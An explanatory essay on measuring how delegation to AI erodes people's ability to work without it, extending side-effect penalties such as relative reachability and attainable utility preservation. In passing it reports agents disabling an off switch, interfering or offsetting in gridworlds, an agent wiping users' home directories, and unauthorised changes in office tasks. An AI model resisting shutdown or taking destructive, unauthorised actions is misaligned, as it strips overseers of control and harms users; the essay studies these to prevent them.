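# Counting the Loss of Human Fallback Capacity as a Side Effect of AI

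## Delegation, human fallback capacity and how side-effect penalties work

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system work that a person or organisation would otherwise do. It usually raises output, but it can also leave the people who delegate less able to do the work themselves, and this loss stays hidden as long as the AI keeps running. Two bodies of research can help measure the loss or account for it in an AI system's objective. Psychologists and economists run experiments in which people work with an AI tool and then lose access to it. Separately, AI safety researchers have developed ways to penalise an artificial agent for damage it causes while pursuing its goal.

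Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 667 people online to solve fraction problems. After a short pretest, one group worked through eleven problems with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5, in a sidebar. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The control group had no AI, only a sidebar with solutions it had already seen. Both sidebars were then removed, and everyone worked on the same three problems alone. The AI group had done better up to that point, but it solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the control group.

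That gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, measured on school arithmetic after a quarter of an hour, so it is weak evidence of what years of delegation do to a professional. An earlier run of the experiment showed a much wider gap (57% against 74%). That run was meant to exclude people who could not do fractions, but weak participants stayed in the AI group because the chatbot had answered for them. The second run removed that bias.

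How well people do a task with AI available (assisted performance) can be a poor guide to how well they do it without AI (unassisted performance). In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 0.22 fewer items a minute alone than their assisted scores implied, while people who had never asked for help improved slightly. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no evidence that earlier AI use harmed people's performance once the assistant was gone, though its follow-up came straight after the task and covered the same material.

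Fallback capacity, which is not a standard term, means what people and organisations could achieve from now on if the AI stopped working. It is broader than their current unassisted performance. For example, a firm whose accountants can no longer close the books unaided would perform badly without AI today, but if it has good manuals and two retired colleagues it can call for help, its fallback capacity over the next six months may be adequate. The definition relies on the AI-withdrawn counterfactual, a hypothetical future in which the AI takes no further action from the present state onward.

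### Charging an agent for side effects

Most research on side effects uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns to collect reward. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, which describes everything relevant, such as where the agent stands and whether the vase is intact. The agent picks an action $a$ and receives a number, the reward $r(s,a)$. The world then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward in the long run, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

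The designer of a reward function can't list every object an agent should leave alone. Suppose an agent earns reward for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. Because the reward doesn't account for the vase, the agent knocks it over. A side-effect penalty is meant to remove the need for a list by subtracting from the reward a general term for changes the agent causes beyond its task.

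Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave an early version as $U = u - \mu R$. Here $u$ scores the task, $R$ measures the AI's impact on the world, and $\mu$ sets how heavily impact counts. They measured impact against a world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a nonzero probability, they imagined sending the start signal through a wire that crosses an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. They proposed describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables (air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange) and penalising the AI for changing the probability of any combination of their values. They reasoned that an AI that took over the world could hardly avoid disturbing some of these variables.

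Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this into something an agent can compute at every step. They assume a no-op, an action by which the agent does nothing, as if someone had switched it off for that step. At time $t$ the agent's total reward is

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

The first term is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In the second term, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that actually follows, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and $\beta$ scales the penalty.

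The scaling factor $\beta$ determines which irreversible effects are worth causing. An agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. With a sensible $\beta$, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but the second or two saved by walking through the vase does not outweigh the penalty for the vase. The formula does not specify a sensible $\beta$, however. Krakovna and colleagues found theirs by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping whichever worked best for each penalty in each test world.

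### Which baseline

The designer chooses the baseline and the measure of deviation separately, and each can go wrong in its own way.

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, but this works only if nothing except the agent changes anything. To show the problem, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. But once the person has eaten, no policy can bring back the uneaten sushi, so the starting state is out of reach and the agent is penalised. The agent therefore scores better by knocking the dish off the belt. This is interference, which means stopping changes that other people or natural processes would have caused. Both penalties they favour, relative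 reachability and attainable utility, led to interference with the starting-state baseline.

The inaction baseline fixes this. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken the no-op at every step since the start, and it is closely related to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty. A different problem appears with a second conveyor belt, which is carrying a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent is rewarded for taking the vase off. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so a rescued vase is a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. The highest-scoring plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. In their tests it appeared whenever the rescue incurred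 any penalty.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing at the latest step. The agent receives the penalty for each action once, when it earns the reward for that action, so it has no ongoing penalty to cancel.

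Side-effect penalties can miss slow effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would also break in the baseline. Inaction rollouts address this by projecting both branches forward with the agent doing nothing and comparing them along the way. Human skills fade over weeks or years, so any penalty for losing them needs something like this.

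Doing nothing is not always a harmless reference point, however. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in a car that would have been wrecked anyway.

### How far from the baseline

The crudest deviation measure is whether the agent can get back to the baseline state at all. After one irreversible act the penalty is already at its maximum, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

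Relative reachability is Krakovna and colleagues' answer. It starts from a number for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance, and the maximum picks out the best policy. The factor $\gamma_r$ is a discount, at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance stops mattering and only the chance of ever arriving counts. The penalty is then

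$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; z_i) - R(s_t; z_i)\big)$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are all the possible states of the world. For each state $z_i$, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline $s'_t$, subtracts its reachability from the actual state $s_t$, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then averages these values over all $n$ states.

A room with three vases that can break but never mend has eight states, if everything else in it is ignored. From the baseline, with all three vases whole, the agent can reach all eight. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only the four in which that vase is broken, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 7/8. The crude measure gives 1 in both cases.

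Attainable utility generalises this. Some things worth keeping are awkward to express as arriving at one particular state, so the measure uses a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions, each standing for some goal the agent might have had:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|, \qquad V_r(\tilde{s}) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_r^{\,k}\, r(\tilde{s}^{\pi}_k)$$

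The attainable utility $V_r(\tilde{s})$ is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect under reward function $r$ by starting in state $\tilde{s}$ and following the best policy for $r$. Here $\tilde{s}$ is either the actual state or the baseline, and $\tilde{s}^{\pi}_k$ is the state the agent occupies after following policy $\pi$ for $k$ steps. The penalty is the average change in attainable utility across all $|\mathcal{R}|$ reward functions.

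Turner and colleagues built a complete method on this idea and named it attainable utility preservation. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op, their agent maximises

$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the maximum discounted reward the agent could still collect under the $i$-th auxiliary reward function if it took action $a$ now. The numerator compares acting with not acting for each auxiliary goal. The denominator cancels the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. The hope is that goals overlap, so that wrecking a factory's equipment, for example, would make many goals harder to achieve, presumably including the one the designers intended. As few as five randomly generated auxiliary functions were enough to steer the agent away from side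 effects.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility penalizes gains as well. Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, then disabling the switch *raises* what the agent can attain, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same in a grid with an off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. However, penalizing gains also discourages improvements people would welcome.

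### From toy worlds to language models

Nearly all of this work dates from 2015 to 2020, and the evidence comes from very small simulated worlds. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to predict what would follow a no-op, and they concede that the exact relative reachability measure is intractable beyond simple grids. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extended attainable utility preservation to environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live and die by fixed rules. These environments are more complex than a grid with one vase but still far simpler than an office.

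The agents people now delegate work to are mostly language models with access to email, files and code, and they do cause harmful side effects. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had wiped users' home directories in a handful of cases while running without a sandbox. Yet as of December 2026, no major developer appears to have published an account of training such a model with a reachability or attainable-utility penalty.

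Developers describe something narrower. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company trained that coding agent alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. That training protects one kind of thing chosen in advance, the user's edits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that it took fewer potentially destructive actions than its predecessor.

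In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trace the line from Krakovna's penalties to present-day agents and observe that researchers outside the companies mostly test for side effects after training. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) is typical. It gave 11 language models 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and found an unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. Checking against such a list can catch an unauthorised email, but not a colleague's gradual loss of the ability to write one. The current work closest to the older penalties is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but uses scores from a panel of overseers, which may be weaker models.

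### Whose options the penalty protects

Applying the original formulas to modern agents would still leave the loss of human fallback capacity uncounted, because the maximum in $R(x;y)$ runs over the *agent's* policies and $V_r$ is the most reward the *agent* could collect. Suppose an AI takes over a firm's payroll, and one auxiliary reward function gives a point for every month in which the staff get their wages on time. On the first day the AI can score a point every month. Two years later the payroll clerks have left or forgotten the procedure, but the AI can still score a point every month. The difference is zero, so the penalty is zero, although the firm could no longer pay anyone if the AI stopped. A more capable agent can make up for more of the lost human capacity, so the penalty misses more of the loss.

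If the description of the state includes what the clerks know, relative reachability should register some loss when "the clerks can run payroll" becomes harder to reach. But the measure depends on how quickly the agent could restore that state, for instance by teaching the clerks again, so the measured loss is small if the agent is a good teacher. With $\gamma_r = 1$, it is zero, provided retraining is certain to succeed eventually. This understates the loss if the AI stops working, because it can then no longer retrain the clerks.

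A penalty for lost fallback capacity therefore has to take its maximum over what people could do after the agent has dropped out. No published penalty appears to have that form. The baselines, deviation measures and scaling factor come from the work described above, but replacing the agent's attainable values with people's is an extension that has no experimental results.

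## Choosing which human capacities and which kind of AI withdrawal to count

To compute a penalty for the loss of what people can do without an AI, we have to choose which people, which tasks and which AI to consider, how long the AI is unavailable, and whether anyone expected its withdrawal. The formulas for side-effect penalties don't specify these choices, which can change the measured loss for the same workplace from zero to an amount that would worry its managers.

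### Whose capacity, and in what form

Individuals are the easiest to test, because researchers can take the tool away and give the same people the same kind of task. There is also a case for counting them on principle, since someone who loses a skill may lose wages or pride in the work even if a colleague still has it. But a total over individuals exaggerates what a group has lost, because the group keeps a skill in reserve as long as some of its members have it. The philosopher Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, gives the example of the US Naval Academy, which brought back basic training in navigation by the stars because it feared that an enemy might jam satellite positioning. Most sailors will never use a sextant at sea, and a few who can may be enough for a fleet.

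An organisation is usually the unit that has to keep working when the AI stops, so it fits the idea of fallback capacity better. Measuring organisations also captures things that tests of individuals miss. Besides skilled people, a department needs institutional knowledge (procedures, records and a sense of whom to ask), infrastructure that runs without the AI (even if only paper forms and a telephone list), and permission to override the AI. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week failing to find anyone on staff able to override the AI scheduling system. Five people on that ward may know how to draw up a rota by hand, but if none of them is allowed to replace the software's rota, the ward has no fallback capacity for rotas. Capacity is limited by whichever requirement is least met, so a score that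 averages skill, knowledge and infrastructure will be too high.

Counting by organisation can miss that several organisations rely on the same people. If forty hospitals each plan to call in the same six retired schedulers, every hospital scores well, but the region has only six schedulers. Training raises a similar problem. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), keeping a worker engaged who produces less than the AI lowers the firm's output now, even though the practice builds skill. One firm can avoid that loss by hiring people whom others have trained, but a whole profession can't. Counting across a profession or a society catches both problems, but it is much harder to do and hides who lost what. A reasonable default is to count at the smallest unit that would have to do the work, then check whether neighbouring units rely on the same reserves.

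Whatever the unit, the test should measure skill at particular tasks. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish skills, which people build and maintain by practice, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory. They expect people who hand a task over completely to get worse at it. They doubt that working memory will suffer much, because research on cognitive training has mostly found gains only on the task people trained on, which suggests that basic abilities are hard to change in either direction. They leave open what decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might do. A general intelligence test would therefore be a poor measure, because its scores could stay flat even if accountants forgot how to close the books.

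### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, acquiring it wrongly

Medical educators have started to distinguish three ways AI can leave someone less capable. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) define deskilling as the decay of a skill through disuse, never-skilling as the failure to develop a skill because AI did the work during training, and mis-skilling as learning something false from the AI's output.

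The evidence for deskilling, mis-skilling and never-skilling is uneven. The evidence for deskilling is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised by Cash and colleagues. Before hospitals introduced an AI detection tool, doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in about 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of patients examined without AI. The evidence for mis-skilling is a randomised trial, described by Tsim and colleagues, in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. Tsim and colleagues find no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. The nearest evidence comes from schools. High-school students who practised mathematics with an AI that would solve the problems for them did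 better in practice than students who had never had it, but worse once it was taken away. A version that probed what they knew, as a tutor would, did not cause this harm.

Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling each call for a different comparison. A before-and-after test catches deskilling but misses never-skilling, because the trainee could not do the task before and still can't, so the difference is zero. The starting-state baseline fails here too, and the relevant comparison is with what the trainee would have learned by now if the AI had not been doing the work. In practice that means finding similar people who trained without AI, and in some professions there will soon be few of them left. Mis-skilling shows up only if the test includes cases on which the AI tends to be wrong. It is also worth asking people how sure they are, because someone who knows they can't read a scan will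 call for help, which is itself a kind of fallback, while someone who is confidently wrong won't. Mis-skilling is not limited to beginners, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* mentions clinicians who abandoned correct first judgements after receiving bad AI advice.

### Which AI stops, for how long, and with how much notice

In the AI-withdrawn counterfactual, "the AI" could mean one product, everything from one supplier, or every AI system in use.

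AI withdrawal usually involves a single product. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that US health systems have been dropping AI tools that patients ignored or that Epic, the company behind many hospitals' electronic records, had made redundant. Losing a tool like that does almost no harm. Counting only the withdrawal of one product also seems fair when the penalty is part of one agent's objective, since an agent can be held responsible only for its own effects.

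Counting only the withdrawal of the agent being penalized has a serious flaw, though. Suppose three interchangeable AI agents serve a department, and each is penalized for the loss people would suffer if that agent alone stopped. If any one stops, the other two can do its work, so all three penalties are zero, even if no clinician in the department can work unaided. Counting every AI system that could take over the same task as withdrawn together avoids this problem, but each agent is then penalized for losses that the others caused and that it may be unable to prevent.

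Withdrawing everything from one supplier is an intermediate option, and makes sense where many products run on the same company's model and would stop together. A customer can also end access. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that a US healthcare organisation blocked an AI tool that advises clinicians because one of its doctors had entered details from the records of over 100 patients. Such a decision probably gives the tool's other users very little notice.

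Withdrawing all AI comes closest to measuring what people can do themselves, rather than how easily they can switch to another AI. An extreme case is an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics, which *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) uses in one of its arguments for protecting certain skills. A pulse would also knock out the patient records and the lights. To avoid attributing the effects of those losses to AI, the comparison has to be with a department that never used AI and suffers the same pulse.

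The longer an outage lasts, the less work can wait until it ends, but the more time people have to relearn skills. Most work can wait out an outage of an hour, when people have only their current skills, but none can wait a year. The counterfactual as worded gives no notice before the AI stops. A notice period would let the AI keep working, and perhaps teaching, for a while longer, which brings back, to a small degree, the problem that a good teacher makes the loss look small.

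An invented endoscopy department shows how much this matters. Its detection rates are 28.4% before AI and 22.4% without AI after relying on it, both taken from the colonoscopy study. Its rate with AI is 34%, because Appiah cites pooled data from 24,000 patients in which AI assistance raised detection by roughly a fifth. Purely for illustration, doctors who go back to working unaided are assumed to regain two percentage points a month until they reach their old rate. The percentages below are the share of patients in whom the department finds an adenoma over the six months after the AI stops.

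| What stops | Notice | What takes over | First month | Six-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product | None | A second product, already installed | 34% | 34% |
| The only supplier | None | Doctors alone for a month, then a new supplier | 22% | 32% |
| All AI | Three months | Doctors who have used the notice to practise | 28% | 28% |
| All AI | None | Doctors who relearn on the job | 22% | 26% |

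The department's six-month average falls below the old 28% only in the last case. At 200 patients a month, that loss amounts to about 24 people over the six months whose adenomas the doctors would once have found. The failure of the only supplier also leaves about 12 such people in its first month, but the average hides them because the new supplier's software more than makes up the number afterwards. Those later detections don't help the 12 patients, so the worst month is a better measure than the average when later gains can't undo the harm.

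The inputs are also questionable. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, collect the criticisms of the colonoscopy study: it covered only nineteen endoscopists, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two other measures of detection did not fall significantly. They also point to a randomised trial that found no benefit from this class of AI. If both criticisms hold, the four rows are nearly the same. However, the last two rows cover only detection, and if all AI stops, the department may also lose the software that books its patients and writes its notes.

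### Which tasks count, and how heavily

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form of the attainable-utility penalty with a weight for each thing of value:

$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{x} w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

For fallback capacity, $x$ would index tasks, $V_x$ would be how well people could do task $x$ without the AI, and $w_x$ would be that task's weight. The choice of $f$ determines whether gains count as well as losses. Turner's attainable utility preservation is the special case in which the weights are equal and $f$ is the absolute value.

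Equal weights can lead an AI to choose the more harmful side effect. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions produce a lot of harmless waste and others a little toxic waste, so the AI does best by choosing a toxic reaction. Raising or lowering the overall penalty doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or may go on releasing toxic waste. The same thing can happen with skills. If a department has twenty tasks with equal weights, an AI that causes staff to forget ten clerical routines gets a penalty of 0.5, while one that causes them to forget how to recognise a deteriorating patient gets a penalty of 0.05.

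Weighting tasks by how often people do them gives reserve skills too little weight, though the data for it are available. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, recalls the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's point from 1983 that automation leaves people with the rare, hard cases while removing the routine practice that kept them good enough to handle them. A pilot hardly ever needs to take over from a failed autopilot, yet that skill should get the most weight. The measured loss also depends on how finely tasks are divided. Research on pilots that Margondai and colleagues cite found that automation left manual flying largely intact but degraded situation awareness, the diagnosis of failures and deciding what to do next. A count that treated "flying the aircraft" as a single task and tested it by hand-flying would have recorded hardly any loss.

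Others would start from a list of skills. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, the information scientist Kevin Crowston suggests that some skills are non-negotiable, including checking a calculation and writing clearly. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* proposes protecting whatever supports human autonomy: the capacity to make informed decisions about one's life, the skills that democratic decision-making depends on, and capacities that AI cannot simulate. That last category is an unreliable guide because AI can simulate more and more capacities, and a skill doesn't become less important once AI can simulate it. For measuring fallback capacity, the most defensible rule seems to be to weight each task by the harm that would follow if nobody could do it until the AI came back, though the rule provides no way to judge that harm.

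### The objection that most lost skills do no harm

People have long given up skills to machines, mostly without regret. Telegraphers lost their craft when the telegraph lines shut down. Accountants stopped adding up columns when spreadsheets arrived and, as Appiah notes, spent more time on tax strategy. Tsim and colleagues, citing Ke and colleagues, give the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread, who never learned to operate without it and do not need to. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. On this view, penalizing an AI for every forgotten skill would mean penalizing it for progress.

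The objection is right about many skills. Losing telegraphy was harmless because people no longer needed it. People still need arithmetic, but calculators hardly ever fail, and when they do, they fail one at a time. No company can switch them all off. A language model that runs in a few companies' data centres can become unavailable to many people at once. So can satellite navigation, which is why the Naval Academy went back to teaching the sextant.

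Preserving core skills after calculators arrived also took more deliberate effort than people remember. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, fears about calculators proved unfounded as schools adapted to preserve core competencies and shifted the emphasis towards higher-order reasoning. This is evidence that a society can keep the important part of a skill if it tries, but weaker evidence that the skill would have survived without that effort. Generative AI may also differ in kind from calculators, since a calculator leaves its user to work out which sum to do and a generative model can do that part too. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with early and limited support, which seems fair.

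A count can also distinguish skills that people chose to give up from those they did not. Belshaw draws on Harry Braverman, who wrote about labour in the 1970s, for the idea that the problem with deskilling is who gets to decide, and reserves the word "unlearning" for when people choose to give up a skill that no longer has any value to them. Many losses don't meet this definition. For example, some of the recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) had not noticed that AI was changing the criteria by which they judged applicants, so they could hardly have chosen to stop setting the criteria themselves.

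It helps, however, to record whether people chose to rely on AI separately from how well they could cope without it. A department that freely chose to let its scan-reading skills lapse is just as helpless in an outage as one whose managers imposed the software. Consent therefore shouldn't change the measured capacity. It can reasonably change the weight given to the loss, but only where the people who agreed would bear the consequences, and doctors can't consent on their patients' behalf.

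### Why fallback capacity matters when no outage is expected

The case for counting lost skills as a backup for outages weakens as AI becomes more reliable, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to care that doesn't depend on anything breaking. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because people control them explicitly, through voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly because these institutions need people, which they think matters more than it appears to. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive, and one that needs an educated workforce and a willing army has historically had to provide schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. A government that lives on oil money instead, an example of what political scientists call a rentier state,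 has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI that replaces human labour to have a similar effect across institutions, even if no AI ever seizes power.

Fallback capacity matters here because it determines whether people can credibly refuse AI. If citizens can't run the tax office and the payroll without it, voting to switch it off would stop their own pensions. The relevant withdrawal is therefore one that people choose, with as much notice as they like, across a whole sector and perhaps for good. The unit to assess is then a profession or a society, and the tasks that deserve weight include some that no one would list when planning for an outage, such as drafting legislation. A penalty that only multiplies the loss by the odds of a failure would leave out the ability to refuse.

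This argument is limited because Kulveit and colleagues are writing about institutions that depend on human work, and a spare capacity to do the work is weaker than that dependence. A government with automated tax collection does not need the goodwill of its former clerks just because they remember how to do the job. Keeping fallback capacity therefore does more to protect people's explicit control than to restore the dependence. The oil analogy is suggestive at best, since Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found oil. A penalty on an AI's actions will also miss some of the loss. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and students to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over, so the skills can disappear before an AI has done anything.

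How much people use AI does not by itself show how much capacity they have lost. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking rough measures of use, such as the AI share of GDP and the proportion of widely consumed content that humans make, but they list as an open question how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces them. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, that alone would not show that anyone had lost power, and many would call it a gain. The post suggests checking whether people can still predict what the system will do, whether they report feeling disempowered, and whether they are rubber-stamping, which can be tested by sending an overseer examples that ought to be rejected.

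A reply to the post gives a musical instrument as a clear example of technology that empowers people. A composer may depend on her piano and write much less without it. But she can still sing as well as she could before she bought it, so her fallback loss is zero no matter how much she plays.

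## Defining a penalty on what people could do without the AI

When an AI runs a firm's payroll, side-effect researchers choose a baseline to represent what the firm would be like today if the AI had never acted. A penalty for lost fallback capacity also has to account for what the firm's staff could do from today if the AI stopped.

Suppose the AI has run payroll for two years and the clerks would need three months to relearn how to do it. The table shows the number of months, out of the next twelve, in which wages would go out on time.

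| Who ran payroll for the past two years | AI works from today | AI is off from today |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 12 | 9 |
| The clerks | 12 | 12 |

The baseline determines which rows to compare, and the evaluation determines which column to use. Published penalties effectively use the "AI works" column, where the difference is zero. The lost fallback capacity is the three-month difference between 12 and 9 in the "AI is off" column. Comparing the two numbers in the top row also gives three months, but that measures how much the AI helps. If a firm's staff could never run payroll, the top-row gap would be twelve months even though the AI had not reduced their capacity.

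### The formula

Let $g$ be a task, such as paying wages, and let $r_g(s)$ score between 0 and 1 how well state $s$ meets it. $W(s,g)$ is the value people can obtain on task $g$ from state $s$ while the AI takes the no-op forever:

$$W(s,g) = (1-\gamma_h)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_h^{\,k}\, r_g(s_k)\right], \qquad s_0 = s$$

The states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are those that follow when people pursue $g$ by some policy $\pi_H^g$ and the AI does nothing at every step. The discount $\gamma_h < 1$ sets the weight on later steps, and the factor $(1-\gamma_h)$ keeps $W$ between 0 and 1. With monthly steps and $\gamma_h = 0.9$, a firm that would pay wages on time every month has $W = 1$, and a firm that would miss the first three months has $W = 0.9^3$, or about 0.73. The first six months then carry 47% of the weight. A designer who cares only about a six-month outage can end the sum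 after six months instead.

The penalty compares the actual state $s_t$ with the baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d_W(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_g w_g \max\big(0,\; W(s'_t, g) - W(s_t, g)\big)$$

The weights $w_g$ add up to 1, and the agent's reward at each step is still its task reward minus $\beta$ times the penalty. The formula is the standard weighted value-difference form that Lindner and colleagues describe, except that $W$, people's unaided value, replaces the agent's value.

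Without the common scale from 0 to 1, a task scored in dollars would swamp one scored in patients. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses the same range for how well a person can attain each goal, but combines the goals differently. From a set of conditions that a measure of one person's power should meet, it derives a rule that raises each attainment score to an exponent greater than 1 and then adds the results. With an exponent of 2, someone who can achieve one goal 95% of the time and another 5% of the time scores about 0.91, while someone who can achieve each half the time scores 0.5. The rule favours reliability, which is attractive in a fallback. However, another of the conditions treats all goals alike, which rules out giving more weight to tasks whose failure would do more harm.

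### What has to change in the original method

The original method already includes a period in which the AI does nothing. To catch delayed damage, Krakovna and colleagues give each state a rollout value:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big)$$

Here $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state the world reaches if the agent does nothing for $k$ steps after time $t$, but $V_x$ is still the most the *agent* could obtain from that state. For payroll, the formula takes the state after three months with the AI idle and the wages unpaid, and measures the most the AI could achieve from there by starting up again. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call measures like this indexical because they depend on what one particular agent can attain.

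To turn this into $W$, the AI has to stay inactive while the formula values each state, and people have to pursue the task. If the AI resumes work, the formula measures assisted performance, and if the AI stays inactive but nobody pursues the task, it measures only what happens by default. $W$ already follows the world with the AI inactive, so there is no need to average over a separate rollout.

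Lindner and colleagues object to inaction rollouts because an agent that jumps can't plan its landing if the rollout freezes it in mid-air. The objection is fair for most side effects, but an AI that people depend on might really stop partway through a task. While it is moving payroll records from one system to another, for example, the staff may not be able to use either system, so $W$ falls for those hours. The penalty then favours moving the records in stages that people could take over.

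The same two changes give a version of relative reachability in which people do the reaching and the AI is off:

$$R_H(x;y) = \max_{\pi_H}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_{\pi_H}(x;y)}\right], \qquad d_{RH}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{i} w_i \max\big(0,\; R_H(s'_t; z_i) - R_H(s_t; z_i)\big)$$

$N_{\pi_H}(x;y)$ now counts people's steps while the AI takes the no-op throughout. The weights $w_i$ replace the equal weights of the original. Krakovna and colleagues suggested this change, along with learning the weights from human feedback. Unequal weights are essential here because most possible states of an office differ only in things like where the chairs are.

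This version suits tasks that people either complete or don't, such as getting a hospital onto paper records, better than continuing work like payroll. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defends single goal states on the grounds that complex tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that has kept two vases intact can also do a job that needs both. Human capacity doesn't always combine this way. Three remaining clerks may be able to run payroll or close the books in a given week, but not both. A task set for fallback capacity therefore needs to include some tasks that people have to do at the same time.

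### Ideal people and modelled people

The definition of $W$ does not specify how people behave once the AI has gone. Following the original method would mean taking the best possible human policy, as $R_H$ does. This gives no penalty for forgotten skills if the state describes the firm's files, computers and headcount but not what the clerks know. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and one available policy always types the right figures into the right boxes. A clerk who has forgotten payroll has the same actions available as one who did it yesterday, so the maximum is the same for both.

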